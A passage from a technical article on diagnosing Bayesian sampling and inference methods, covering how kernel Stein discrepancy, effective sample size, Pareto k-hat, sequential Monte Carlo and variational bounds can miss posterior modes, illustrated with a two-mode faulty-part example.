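where Pr(k|θ) is the probability that a draw at θ came from component k. The weights enter only through these probabilities. Near any one of several well-separated modes, one probability is practically 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient there is that of a single component.

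The two-mode posterior's score at θ = 0 differs from that of N(0,1) by about 6 × 10⁻³³. The difference becomes noticeable only near the barrier at 6.38, and fewer than one in ten billion draws from N(0,1) get that far. With the IMQ kernel, the KSD between N(0,1) and the posterior is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and a sample would need nearly 10¹⁸ draws to distinguish this from sampling noise. Even if the near mode held only a millionth of the posterior probability, the KSD would be only about 10⁻⁵.

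This is consistent with Gorham and Mackey's convergence theorem, because the KSD is not exactly zero. But the bounded Lipschitz distance here is about 0.016, so an inequality of the form "distance ≤ C·KSD" would need a C of nearly ten million.

The KSD is much better at detecting the opposite error, in which some draws fall where the posterior has almost no probability. If the posterior is N(0,1) and 1% of the draws are wrongly around 12, the KSD is about 0.10, which 1,000 draws are enough to detect. The KSD is a sum over the draws, so these misplaced draws increase it, while a region with no draws adds nothing.

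Wenliang and Kanagawa took a sample that covered only one of a target's two separated components and computed the Fisher divergence, which is half the average squared difference between two scores. It was 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ when that component held half of the target's probability and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ when it held only 0.1%. For both Gaussian and IMQ kernels, at five widths from 0.5 to 10, the function g that best separates the sample from the target was practically zero everywhere.

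In Gorham and Mackey's own test on two modes, the KSD of a sample from only one mode stayed clearly above zero because the modes overlapped. The target was an equal mixture of bell curves with centers only 3 standard deviations apart, so about 7% of the draws from one curve land past the midpoint, where the gradient does depend on the mixture weights.

### Thinning can spoil a correct sample

Stein thinning uses the KSD to choose a small subset of an MCMC run, repeatedly adding the point that gives the subset the lowest KSD. Bénard, Staber and Da Veiga (2023), in *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning*, drew 3,000 exact samples from a two-dimensional mixture with 20% of its probability in the left mode, then thinned them to 300. Over 100 repetitions, an average of 53% of the selected points were in the left mode.

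The hand calculation explains the pull toward one half. The sample {11, 12, 13} scores 0.34 against the two-mode posterior, the same as {−1, 0, 1}, although one implies certain harm and the other none. The terms between distant modes are negligible, so a sample that places a fraction w of its weight on one triple and the rest on the other has

$$\mathrm{KSD}\approx 0.34\,\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}.$$

This is smallest at w = 1/2, where it is 0.24, while the correct weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.33. Bénard and colleagues prove more generally that when the modes are far enough apart and fit equally well, the weight that minimizes the discrepancy is close to 1/2 whatever the true weight is. If an analyst thinned 10,000 exact draws from the two-mode posterior to 100, the estimated harm probability could rise from about 0.01 to about 0.5.

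Thinning can also select points between the modes. At a minimum or saddle point of the density the gradient is zero, so a point there pays no penalty for its gradient. Bénard and colleagues prove that m points stacked at such a place have a lower KSD² than m exact draws have on average, provided that

$$m<1+\frac{\ell^2\,\mathbb E_\pi\|s\|^2}{2\beta d}.$$

Here ℓ is the width of the kernel and β is its exponent, now with a positive sign. In the two-mode example, with β = 1/2 and ℓ = 10, up to 100 points stacked at the barrier would score better than the same number of exact draws. Users commonly set ℓ to the median distance between points, which grows like √(2d) when every direction has unit variance. The limit is then about 2d + 1, so in 100 dimensions a thinned sample needs more than about 200 points to avoid this problem. More widely separated modes raise the limit, and no sample size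 avoids the problem for every target.

### Putting the weights back

Bénard and colleagues add two terms to the quantity that thinning minimises. The first penalises points where the log density curves upward, which removes the points at the barrier. The second subtracts λ times the average log density, which penalises points in lower modes more heavily. The second term needs only the numerator of Bayes' rule, because log Z shifts the objective equally for every candidate. On the mixture with 20% in the left mode, the corrected method put 11% there, so it overcorrected.

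They prove that some value of λ gives the right weights, but finding it would require knowing those weights. They therefore use λ = 1/m, which worked best in their experiments. This default relies on modes with higher peaks holding more probability. If one mode is twice as wide as another in each of ten dimensions and both hold the same probability, the wider mode's peak is 1,024 times lower, and the penalty favors points from the narrower one. Thinning also can't select points from a mode that the chain never visited.

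To detect missing modes, Wenliang and Kanagawa blur the sample with random noise and temper the target. For each noise level, they choose the tempering power that gives the lowest KSD, then report the highest of these values. In the two-mode example, noise of variance 9 turns N(0,1) into N(0,10). This makes the far mode detectable, because 2% of the blurred draws fall beyond the barrier, where the gradient points toward 12. However, the modified score can be above zero for a perfect sample, so it has no fixed threshold, and in their tests it could not reliably identify the correct weights.

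Blurring the target with the same noise would be more principled. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) explains that the gradient of a blurred mixture is also an average of component gradients, weighted by the probability of each component at that point. Once the blurred components overlap, those probabilities vary over a region that the draws reach. But computing the blurred posterior density requires integrating over the posterior, which is the original problem. The noise level must also match the distance between components. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, when a model is trained by matching gradients, the signal about the weights at any fixed noise level vanishes as the components move apart.

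*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that matching second derivatives of the log density leaves the same blindness. Zhang et al. (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, propose other divergences that reduce it and illustrate them on density estimation, where the data are already draws from the target. Also for density estimation, *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) suggests clustering the data, fitting each cluster separately and weighting the fits by the number of points in each cluster. An analyst with MCMC output could likewise score each mode separately, but the number of draws in each mode is the quantity in doubt.

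## Using importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo

A kernel Stein discrepancy depends on the gradient of the log density, which hardly reflects how much probability each mode holds. Importance sampling uses the density itself, so it can weight the modes correctly as long as some draws land in each of them.

### Importance weights and effective sample size

The user draws θ₁, …, θ_N from a proposal q, a distribution that is easy to sample, and gives each draw the weight

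$$W_i=\frac{p(y\mid\theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}.$$

A draw counts for more where q puts too little probability. The self-normalised estimator of the posterior average of h is

$$\frac{\sum_i W_i\,h(\theta_i)}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

The unknown Z cancels, but this introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z.

In the faulty-part example, suppose q is the prior. Each weight is then a likelihood, 0.99 for a sound part and 0.09 for a faulty one. Among 1,000 draws, about 900 parts are sound and 100 are faulty, so the estimated harm probability is 100 × 0.09 / (900 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.09), or 0.01.

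Users usually judge a set of weights by its effective sample size,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ESS}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

which is N if all weights are equal and close to 1 if one weight dominates. The 1,000 draws from the prior have an ESS of 917. For the harm probability, however, they are as accurate as about 9,000 independent posterior draws, because the prior visits the far mode ten times as often as the posterior does.

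Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace this discrepancy to the formula's derivation. The derivation starts from the ratio of the variances of two estimates, one from N posterior draws and one from N weighted draws. Two Taylor approximations then remove h, the function being averaged, and leave N divided by one plus the variance of the weights, scaled to average 1. The result can't exceed N, so it never shows that a proposal beats direct sampling. It also can't fall below 1, even when the weighted estimate has infinite variance.

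A proposal that misses a mode causes a more dangerous error, because the ESS may not reveal it. In the two-mode example with q = N(0,1), the scaled weight is again 0.99 + 0.01·e^(12θ−72), which is practically constant over a million draws. The ESS is therefore about a million, although the estimated harm probability is 0. The true variance of the weights is 0.01²·(e¹⁴⁴ − 1), or about 3 × 10⁵⁸, which would give an ESS of about 3 × 10⁻⁵³ in the same formula.

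### How many draws are enough

Nearly all of that variance comes from possible draws near θ = 24, where even the posterior has almost no probability. The variance of the weights can therefore greatly overstate the number of draws needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the KL divergence from the posterior to the proposal is a better guide to that number.

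Let w = π/q be the scaled weight and L = KL(π‖q), which is the average of log w under the posterior. With n = e^(L+t) draws and a known Z, the average error in the estimate of a function h is at most

$$\|h\|\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\Pr_\pi(\log w>L+t/2)}\right),$$

where ‖h‖ is the root-mean-square size of h under the posterior. They prove a similar result for the self-normalised estimator. Conversely, if n is well below e^L, the estimate of the constant function h = 1 is probably far too low. If log w stays within about s of its average under the posterior, the number of draws needed is therefore e^L, up to a factor of order e^(±s).

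Suppose the target is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, and the proposal tosses a fair coin. Then the KL divergence L is 8.2, and e^L is about 3,700 draws. A calculation based on the variance gives 2.8 million. But the spread s is 3.9, so the KL estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 50 in either direction. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^L never exceeds one plus the variance of the weights, and that e^L can be finite when the variance is infinite. The first term of the error bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many draws.

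L depends on the posterior, so the user seldom knows it. Users commonly estimate the variance of the result from the observed weights instead, and stop sampling when the estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is unsound. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size, the same for every target and proposal, at which the test passes with probability at least 1 − 4ε. Some problems need far more draws than that, so the test passes on them too early. The paper's upper bound on this sample size is about 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, so the theorem does not show that the test fails at practical sample sizes. In the coin example, though, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, including sizes where the actual error was large.

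They expect estimates of the KL divergence to fail in the same way, because those estimates also rely on importance sampling having worked. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an ESS based on the KL divergence of the observed weights from equal weights. In the two-mode example, this ESS would also be almost N.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest monitoring the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. A small share is necessary for convergence, and they expect it to be sufficient in many natural problems. They also give a counterexample. The target puts half of its probability on one of N points and spreads the rest evenly, while the proposal is uniform. Until a draw hits that point, all the weights are equal and the largest share is tiny.

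The rule of e^L draws also breaks down in the two-mode example, which has the same structure. There L is 0.66, so the rule gives about 2 draws, but log w is not concentrated around its average. Under the posterior, log w is −0.01 with probability 0.99 and around 67 with probability 0.01. Two draws are enough to estimate Z to within 1%, but not to estimate the harm probability. For a single event, the theorem uses the posterior restricted to that event. For harm, this gives a KL divergence of 72, so estimating its probability takes roughly 10³¹ draws.

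### Pareto smoothing and k-hat

The largest observed weights give some information about weights that have not yet appeared, because they suggest how fast the tail of the weight distribution falls. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) uses this information both to stabilize the estimate and to warn the user. For S draws, the method has four steps.

1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S. For 4,000 draws, M is about 190.
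2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed a threshold u. Under this distribution, an excess is larger than x with probability (1 + kx/σ)^(−1/k). The estimate of k is k-hat.
3. Replace the M weights by the values that the fitted distribution predicts for them in order of size, but never by more than the largest raw weight.
4. Warn the user if k-hat exceeds 0.7.

A larger k means a heavier tail. The weights have finite variance if k is below 0.5, and their mean is infinite if k is 1 or more. In simulations, Vehtari and colleagues found that the smoothed estimate converged at a useful rate when k was between 0.5 and 0.7. Above 0.7, convergence was too slow to be practical, and the error estimates were unreliable.

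This check works well when the proposal is too narrow around a mode it has found. For a posterior N(0,1) and a proposal N(0, s²) with s below 1, the tail of the weights has k = 1 − s². A proposal half as wide as the posterior has k = 0.75, which is above the limit, even though the raw weights in a small sample might look harmless.

In the two-mode example, k-hat fails because of rounding error. The weights' excess over 0.99 is proportional to e^(12θ), which has a very heavy tail, and k-hat doesn't depend on the scale of the excesses. With exact arithmetic and 4,000 draws, k-hat would therefore be around 5, a clear warning. But the excess is below 10⁻¹⁵ for all but about one of those draws, so software that keeps 16 digits has little to fit except rounding error. If the far mode were a flat block between 9 and 15 instead of a bell curve, every observed weight would be exactly 0.99, and more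 digits wouldn't help.

Vehtari and colleagues also recommend computing a separate k-hat for each function of interest h, using √(1+h²) times the weight when h can be zero. For the harm indicator, this k-hat is the same as the one for the weights alone, because h is 0 at every draw.

### Weight collapse in high dimension

With many unknowns, the weights can fail even if the posterior has a single mode. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008) studied this problem in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* because weather forecasters wanted to combine observations with models that have more than a million unknowns. In their simplest model, the d unknowns have prior N(0, I), which is also the proposal, and each is observed with independent N(0, 1) noise.

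The log weight of a draw is a sum of d terms, one for each coordinate, so its spread grows like √d. The gaps between the largest few log weights among n draws, measured in units of that spread, shrink only like 1/√(log n). The largest log weight therefore exceeds the next by an amount of order √(d/log n). When this gap is large, the largest weight exceeds all the others combined, and the weighted sample is practically a single point, however broad the posterior is.

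Bengtsson and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the largest weight's share tends to 1 if log n grows more slowly than d^(1/3). In the Gaussian case, they argue that this happens whenever log n grows more slowly than d. Their simulations used d^2.5 draws, which is 316 in 10 dimensions, about 17,700 in 50 and 100,000 in 100, and the largest weight still moved toward 1 as d grew. Heavy-tailed Cauchy noise slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

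The KL rule explains these results. In this model L averages (d/2)·ln 2, so e^L is typically about 2^(d/2), or 32 draws in 10 dimensions, 34 million in 50 and 10¹⁵ in 100. Only directions that the data inform count toward d, so *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) states the required sample size in terms of an effective dimension. Collapse is at least visible in the output, because the ESS falls to nearly 1.

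### Reweight, resample, move

Sequential Monte Carlo avoids the collapse by approaching the posterior in stages. The user picks a series of distributions μ₀, …, μ_S, where μ₀ is easy to sample and μ_S is the posterior. A common choice is to multiply the prior by the likelihood^β, with β rising from 0 to 1 over the stages. The algorithm draws N points, called particles, from μ₀ and then repeats three steps for each stage s.

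1. Reweight: give each particle the ratio of the unnormalised density of μ_s to that of μ_{s−1}.
2. Resample: draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Move: apply t steps of a Markov chain whose long-run distribution is μ_s to each particle.

The moves separate the copies that resampling creates. The product of the average weights over all stages estimates the ratio of the posterior's normalising constant to that of μ₀.

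*Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators* (Marion, Mathews and Schmidler, 2018) compares the computation needed for sequential Monte Carlo with that for plain importance sampling. Let Γ be the largest ratio between the posterior density and the starting density. The paper's bound on the number of draws for importance sampling grows with Γ², while its bound for sequential Monte Carlo grows roughly with ln Γ multiplied by the time the moves take to mix. In the 100-dimensional model above, Γ² is typically around 10⁷³, while ln Γ is about 85.

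Resampling also hides problems, because it makes all weights equal and the ESS formula then gives N. Elvira and colleagues point out that this happens even if all N particles are copies of the same one. Resampling also adds noise. For the faulty part with 1,000 particles from the prior, it raises the standard error of the estimated harm probability from 0.001 to 0.0033. Users should therefore compute both the ESS and the estimates before resampling.

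### From the limit theorem to finite-sample bounds

The usual guarantee is a central limit theorem. As N grows with the stages fixed, √N times the error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. Marion and colleagues credit the first version to Del Moral and Guionnet and an extension to Chopin. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept this kind of asymptotic guarantee. In the two-mode example, the guarantee holds for a run that starts from N(0,1) and tempers toward the posterior, but with any feasible number of particles the run would almost certainly return 0.

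Marion and colleagues prove a bound for finite N. Let W be an upper limit on the weights at every stage, and let C be an upper limit on the factor by which the normalising constant falls from one stage to the next. For a function h between −1 and 1, the error is at most ε with probability at least 3/4 if

$$N\ge\tfrac12\ln(128S)\,\max\left(9W^2C^2,\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad t\ge\max_s\tau_s\!\left(\frac1{8NS},2\right).$$

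Here τ_s(δ, 2) is the number of steps that the chain for stage s needs to get within total variation distance δ of μ_s from any 2-warm start. A start is 2-warm if it gives no event more than twice its probability under μ_s. The user can raise the 3/4 probability by running the algorithm several times and taking the median.

The proof works stage by stage. If the particles at one stage behave like independent draws from their distribution, and the average weight is close to its true mean, then resampling produces a 2-warm start for the next stage. After t steps, each particle's distribution is so close to μ_s that a coupling makes the particle equal an exact draw, except with tiny probability. The particles therefore behave like independent draws again. After the last stage, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error.

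With ten stages and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 36,000 particles if WC is below 33, which depends on how the stages are chosen. Suppose the starting distribution is a standard bell curve in ten dimensions and the posterior is a bell curve with 20 times the precision (the inverse of the variance). Ten equal steps in β give a density ratio of 205 at the first stage, and the theorem then requires 1.35 million particles. If each of the ten stages instead multiplies the precision by the same factor, the ratio stays at 4.5 and 36,000 particles are enough.

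The requirement on t is harder to meet, because the user must already know the mixing time at every stage, or at least an upper bound on it from a drift or curvature proof. *Improved Bounds for Context-Dependent Evolutionary Models Using Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), for example, proves a mixing bound for a chain that must begin from a warm start. Warm starts are hard to obtain, so the mixing bound rarely applies by itself. Sequential Monte Carlo supplies the warm starts, and combining the two proofs gives a finite-sample error bound for the whole algorithm.

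In the two-mode example with N(0,1) proposals, the spectral gap at the last stage is at most 7.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the version of the theorem for chains with a known gap requires at least 22 million moves per particle. But particles that start from the prior don't need to cross between modes, because the weights correct the modes' shares. *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators on Multimodal Target Distributions* (2022) covers such cases by using mixing times within each region instead of across the whole space. The user has to specify regions that account for all the modes.

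Errors in the modes' shares can also build up, because samples don't cross between modes to correct them. *Time-complexity of sampling from a multimodal distribution using sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) bounds this growth. Each stage adds a sampling error of order 1/√N and multiplies the existing error by at most one plus twice the sum of the relative changes in the modes' shares. For the faulty part with ten equal steps in β, that factor is about 1.43 per stage, or 36 over the whole run.

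If the run starts from N(0,1), the weights have no upper limit, so the theorem of Marion and colleagues gives no bound, just as Johnson's coupling bound gave none.

### Bounding the evidence from both sides

If a sampler misses part of the posterior, its estimate of Z is usually too low. An upper bound on Z would reveal the shortfall. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) obtains one for data simulated from the model.

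The lower bound comes from annealed importance sampling. This method moves a single particle through a series of distributions without resampling and multiplies its weights along the way. The product, averaged over repeated runs, is an unbiased estimate Ẑ of Z if the starting density is normalised. Since Ẑ is never negative, Markov's inequality limits how far it can overshoot:

$$\Pr(\ln\hat Z>\ln Z+b)<e^{-b}.$$

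There is no similar limit on how far the estimate can fall short. An upper bound requires showing that no probability has been missed, which Grosse and colleagues expect to be harder than pointing to the probability already found.

An exact draw from the posterior solves this problem, and simulated data provide one. The user draws θ from the prior and then y from the likelihood given θ. This produces pairs with the same joint distribution as drawing y first and then θ from the posterior given y, so the θ that generated the simulated data is an exact posterior draw for those data. Annealing from this draw back to the prior gives an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so the reciprocal of that estimate is unlikely to be far below Z. Z then lies between the forward and reverse estimates with high probability, and the two converge as the number of stages grows.

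*Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) extends the method to the samples themselves. On average, the gap between the two log estimates is at least KL(q‖π) + KL(π‖q), where q is the distribution of the forward run's final point. The gap therefore widens if the run misses a region of the posterior or visits one that has no posterior probability.

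A narrow gap between the forward and reverse estimates in one simulated case doesn't show that both are accurate. Suppose the annealing for the faulty part starts from N(0,1), and the user keeps only simulated parts with a clean inspection. For 99% of these, the exact draw lies near 0, and both runs stay in the near mode and return 0.891 for Z, although the true value is 0.9. The guarantee allows this, since it permits an error of 0.01 in ln Z with probability up to 0.99. For the remaining 1% of parts, the exact draw lies near 12, and the reverse estimate of ln Z is usually more than ten nats too high. The user would need about 300 parts with clean inspections to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these cases.

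Grosse and colleagues treat agreement to within one nat as good enough for comparing models, but it would allow a missing share as large as 63%. A user who wants to bound a small harm probability needs far closer agreement across many simulated datasets.

Even then, the result holds only for simulated data. The reverse run must start from an exact posterior draw, which is not available for the real data. The real posterior may also be much harder to sample than those for the simulated data. Suppose two sensors measure the same load, and the model assumes that each sensor's error follows Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. When the readings nearly agree, the posterior has one mode. When they differ by 30 units, it has a mode near each reading. Fewer than two in a million pairs simulated from the model differ by that much,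 so the tests would almost certainly cover only the easy case. In practice, one broken sensor is enough to produce a pair that far apart.

Grosse and colleagues offer a protocol called BREAD to reduce this risk and built it into the probabilistic programming systems WebPPL and Stan. The user first fits the model's hyperparameters (the settings that govern its priors) to the real data and simulates new data from the fitted values. The user then measures the gap on the simulated data and checks that the algorithm behaves similarly on both datasets. Fitting the hyperparameters first makes the simulated problem resemble the real one, but the comparison on the real data can use only forward runs. If those runs all settle near the same sensor's reading, they will agree with each other about as well as the runs on the simulated data do.

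## Using variational inference and checking its fit

Annealing runs can give a lower bound on the evidence Z. Variational inference also computes a lower bound, and it searches a family of distributions for the one that gives the highest bound.

### The evidence lower bound

Let γ(θ) = p(y|θ)p(θ) be the numerator of Bayes' rule, so that the posterior is π = γ/Z. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) of an approximation q is

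$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb E_q\left[\ln\gamma(\theta)-\ln q(\theta)\right].$$

Replacing γ by Z·π gives

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\ln Z-\mathbb E_q\left[\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}\right]=\ln Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The gap between ln Z and the ELBO is exactly the KL divergence KL(q‖π), which is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every q, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount, and the user can do this without knowing Z.

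Without Z, however, the size of the gap is unknown. For the faulty part and q = N(0,1), the ELBO is ln 0.891, or −0.115, while ln Z is ln 0.9, or −0.105. The gap is 0.010. If the inspector missed every fault instead of 9% of them, the far mode would hold 10% of the posterior and the gap would be 0.106, but the ELBO of N(0,1) would still be −0.115. Convergence means only that the optimizer has found a place where the ELBO stops rising, so it is not evidence of accuracy. *Variational Inference* (2016), a review for statisticians, notes that the method lacks even MCMC's asymptotic guarantee. More computation brings the optimizer closer to the best member of the family, which may be far from the posterior.

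Differences between ELBOs are more informative, because for the same posterior they equal differences in KL divergence. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) warns that an unknown constant in the ELBO can change when the user rewrites the model in other variables. The comparison is therefore valid only if both ELBOs include the same constants.

### What the KL divergence overlooks

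KL(q‖π) averages ln(q/π) under q, so a region where q has no probability adds nothing, however much posterior probability lies there. A region where q has probability and the posterior has almost none adds a lot. If q matches some modes exactly and misses others that hold a share w of the posterior, the divergence is only −ln(1−w), which is 0.01 for a missing 1% and 0.69 for a missing half. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) reports that the divergence of a variational approximation can easily lie anywhere from 1 to nearly 500, so a fit that misses half of the posterior looks good by comparison.

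In the two-mode example, no single bell curve is close to the posterior in both modes. The curve with the posterior's own mean and variance is N(0.12, 2.43). Its divergence is about 0.29, compared with 0.01 for N(0,1), because it puts more probability where the posterior has little. The optimizer therefore selects N(0,1), which gives a harm probability near 10⁻¹⁹. The wider curve would hardly be better, since it gives 6 × 10⁻⁹ when the posterior's harm probability is 0.01.

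A mixture of two bell curves can match this posterior exactly, but only if the optimizer finds the second mode. If both components start near 0, almost none of their draws land where the mode at 12 affects the density, so the optimizer is unlikely to move a component there. A separate fit that starts near 12 converges to N(12,1), whose ELBO is ln 0.009, or −4.71. The two ELBOs differ by ln 99, the log ratio of the modes' true weights. A user who has found both modes can therefore weight them correctly if each fit is close to its own mode. A fit with a divergence of 1 from its mode would make that mode's weight too small by a factor of 2.7.

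The same preference for staying inside the posterior also shrinks variances. Many users choose a mean-field family, in which the unknowns are independent under q. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian with two unknowns, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. If q gives each unknown an independent N(0, s²), then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\frac{s^2}{1-\rho^2}-1-\ln s^2+\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

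The divergence is smallest at s² = 1−ρ², the variance of one unknown when the other is held fixed. For ρ = 0.9, the fitted standard deviation is 0.44 instead of the true value of 1, and the remaining divergence is 0.83. The posterior is a narrow ridge along the diagonal, and a wider q would put more probability outside it. The true probability that the first unknown exceeds 3 is 0.00135, while the fit gives about 3 × 10⁻¹².

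Variational inference does not always understate the variance, so users can't fix the problem by widening every result. In the example above, the difference between the two unknowns has a variance of 0.2, and the fit gives 0.38. The eight-schools model estimates the effect of a treatment at each of eight schools, and the effects share an unknown spread. Yao and colleagues found that a Gaussian fit to this model overstated the posterior standard deviation of all eight effects because it put the spread too high.

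### Errors from the optimizer and from noise

Even a perfect optimizer could not remove the error that comes from the family's limits. A real optimizer adds more error if it stops before reaching the best member, and it works with noisy estimates of the ELBO's gradient. To fit N(μ, σ²), it draws ξ from N(0,1), sets θ = μ + σξ, computes how ln γ(θ) − ln q(θ) changes with μ and σ, and adjusts both slightly in the direction that increases this difference. People call this black-box variational inference because it uses only the log numerator, ln γ, and its gradient.

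Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026), in *The Curious Case of the Default Settings*, separated these errors from those caused by the choice of family by fitting a Gaussian to a posterior that was itself a one-dimensional Gaussian. They tested three widely used packages, PyMC, NumPyro and TensorFlow Probability. With PyMC's defaults, one random draw per step and an optimizer called Adagrad_Window, the fitted standard deviation settled about 5% too high and stayed there for over a million steps. Either using 100 draws per step or switching to the Adam optimizer removed the bias. The other two packages, which they ran with Adam, showed only small oscillations.

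A user who watched the ELBO would probably miss this error. A standard deviation that is 5% too large lowers the ELBO by 0.0025, while a one-draw estimate of the ELBO has a standard deviation of 0.07. It takes about 3,500 draws to make that drop twice as large as the standard error. Yet the approximation makes the probability of lying more than four true standard deviations above the mean 2.2 times too high.

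All three packages stop after a set number of steps, whether or not the fit has settled. PyMC's default is 10,000. Yao and colleagues show how much the stopping rule can matter in a regression with 100 coefficients and 10,000 observations. They computed k-hat, which estimates how heavy the tail of the importance weights is and has a usual limit of 0.7. K-hat was 4.4 when the optimizer stopped at a relative ELBO change of 10⁻², the default recommendation, and 0.61 when the threshold was 10⁻⁵.

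The defaults also set the starting point. PyMC always starts from the same point for a given model, so repeating the run can't reveal another mode. NumPyro draws the starting mean uniformly between −2 and 2, and TensorFlow Probability draws it from N(0,1). In the two-mode example, practically all starts from either package would lead to the near mode. Andersen and colleagues also fitted a parameter that must lie between 0 and 1. TensorFlow Probability doesn't transform such parameters by default, so the Gaussian drifted outside the allowed range and the software returned a meaningless fit without raising an error.

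### What convergence proofs cover

Domke, Gower and Garrigos (2023) point out in *Provable convergence guarantees for black-box variational inference* that people widely use black-box variational inference without a proof that its optimization succeeds. Many standard proofs assume that the gradient noise is bounded, but here it isn't. For example, if the posterior is N(0,1) and the approximation is N(μ,σ²), the one-draw gradient for μ has variance σ², which has no upper limit. Domke and colleagues show that the noise grows at most quadratically for Gaussian families with a full covariance matrix, then prove convergence for two variants of stochastic gradient descent.

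*On the Convergence of Black-Box Variational Inference* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence for a broader class of families when the gradient of the log posterior changes at a bounded rate. It also finds that some common ways of encoding the scale of q, such as nonlinear transformations, can slow convergence. Earlier guarantees applied to weighted averages of the optimizer's positions, but software usually returns the last position. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (Vaidyan, Alacaoglu and Friedlander, 2026) proves a guarantee for the last position when the objective is convex. After T steps, the expected shortfall in the ELBO is of order 1/√T if the user fixes T in advance, and larger by a factor of ln T otherwise. Reducing the shortfall tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many steps.

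The guarantee that Domke and colleagues describe as rigorous for realistic inference problems is about the optimizer. The objective is convex for log-concave posteriors, where the Langevin bounds can already give a user certified draws. In the two-mode example it has two separate minima, at N(0,1) and N(12,1), so the result of Vaidyan and colleagues doesn't apply. Their rate also contains constants that the user would have to bound, such as the distance from the starting point to the best member. In the correlated example, even the exact mean-field optimum gives 0.44 instead of 1.

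### Bounding the gap from above

A proven upper limit Z̄ on the evidence would turn the ELBO into a certificate, because KL(q‖π) is then at most ln Z̄ − ELBO(q). For a harm claim there is a sharper inequality than Kullback's. Merging all values of θ into two outcomes, harm and no harm, can only lower the KL divergence. If q gives harm practically no probability, the merged divergence is −ln(1−p), where p is the true harm probability. Hence

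$$p\le 1-\frac{e^{\mathrm{ELBO}(q)}}{\bar Z}.$$

For the faulty part, an analyst who hasn't worked through the faulty case can still prove that Z is at most 0.991, which gives the earlier bound of 0.101. With the exact Z of 0.9, the bound is 0.01, almost exactly the true value. A small divergence is therefore good evidence when the user can prove that it is small. To certify a limit of 10⁻⁶ this way, Z̄ and e^ELBO would have to agree to about one part in a million, so the fit would have to be extremely close and the limit on Z tight.

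Users more often estimate an upper bound from random draws. Huggins and colleagues use the χ upper bound (CUBO):

$$\mathrm{CUBO}(q)=\tfrac12\ln\mathbb E_q\left[\left(\frac{\gamma(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\right)^2\right]\ge\ln Z.$$

The inequality holds because the average weight γ/q under q is Z, and the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean. The exact CUBO for N(0,1) in the faulty-part example is about 67, because the weights have enormous variance. An estimate of this upper bound from a million draws is −0.115, which equals the ELBO and is below the true ln Z.

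Huggins and colleagues turn such estimates into bounds on means and standard deviations. They first show that a small divergence isn't enough. If the posterior is a Student t distribution with just over two degrees of freedom and the approximation is N(0,1), the KL divergence stays below 0.12 while the posterior variance can be arbitrarily large. Their method adds the missing information about scale:

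1. Fit q by minimizing the CUBO, and fit a second approximation η by maximizing the ELBO.
2. Compute H = 2(CUBO(q) − ELBO(η)). This is at least ln E_q[(π/q)²], which is at least KL(π‖q).
3. Bound the Wasserstein-2 distance by

$$W_2(q,\pi)\le C\left(e^{H}-1\right)^{1/4},\qquad C=2\min_{\theta_0}\left(\mathbb E_q\|\theta-\theta_0\|^4\right)^{1/4}.$$

If W₂ is at most ε, the mean and every standard deviation are off by at most ε.

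The bound requires q to have a finite fourth moment and the posterior to have no probability where q has none. H must also be finite, so Huggins and colleagues suggest using a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with 40 degrees of freedom for q. They trust the CUBO estimate only if k-hat is at most 0.7.

The fourth root makes the bound loose. For q = N(0,1), C is 2.63, so H = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.83. A bound of 0.1 requires H to be about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows four of their fits, where "width" is the posterior's largest standard deviation in any direction.

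| Fit | k-hat | Bound on W₂ | Error in means | Error in standard deviations | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools, original variables | 0.88 | 983 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Eight schools, rewritten variables | 0.55 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 9.7 |
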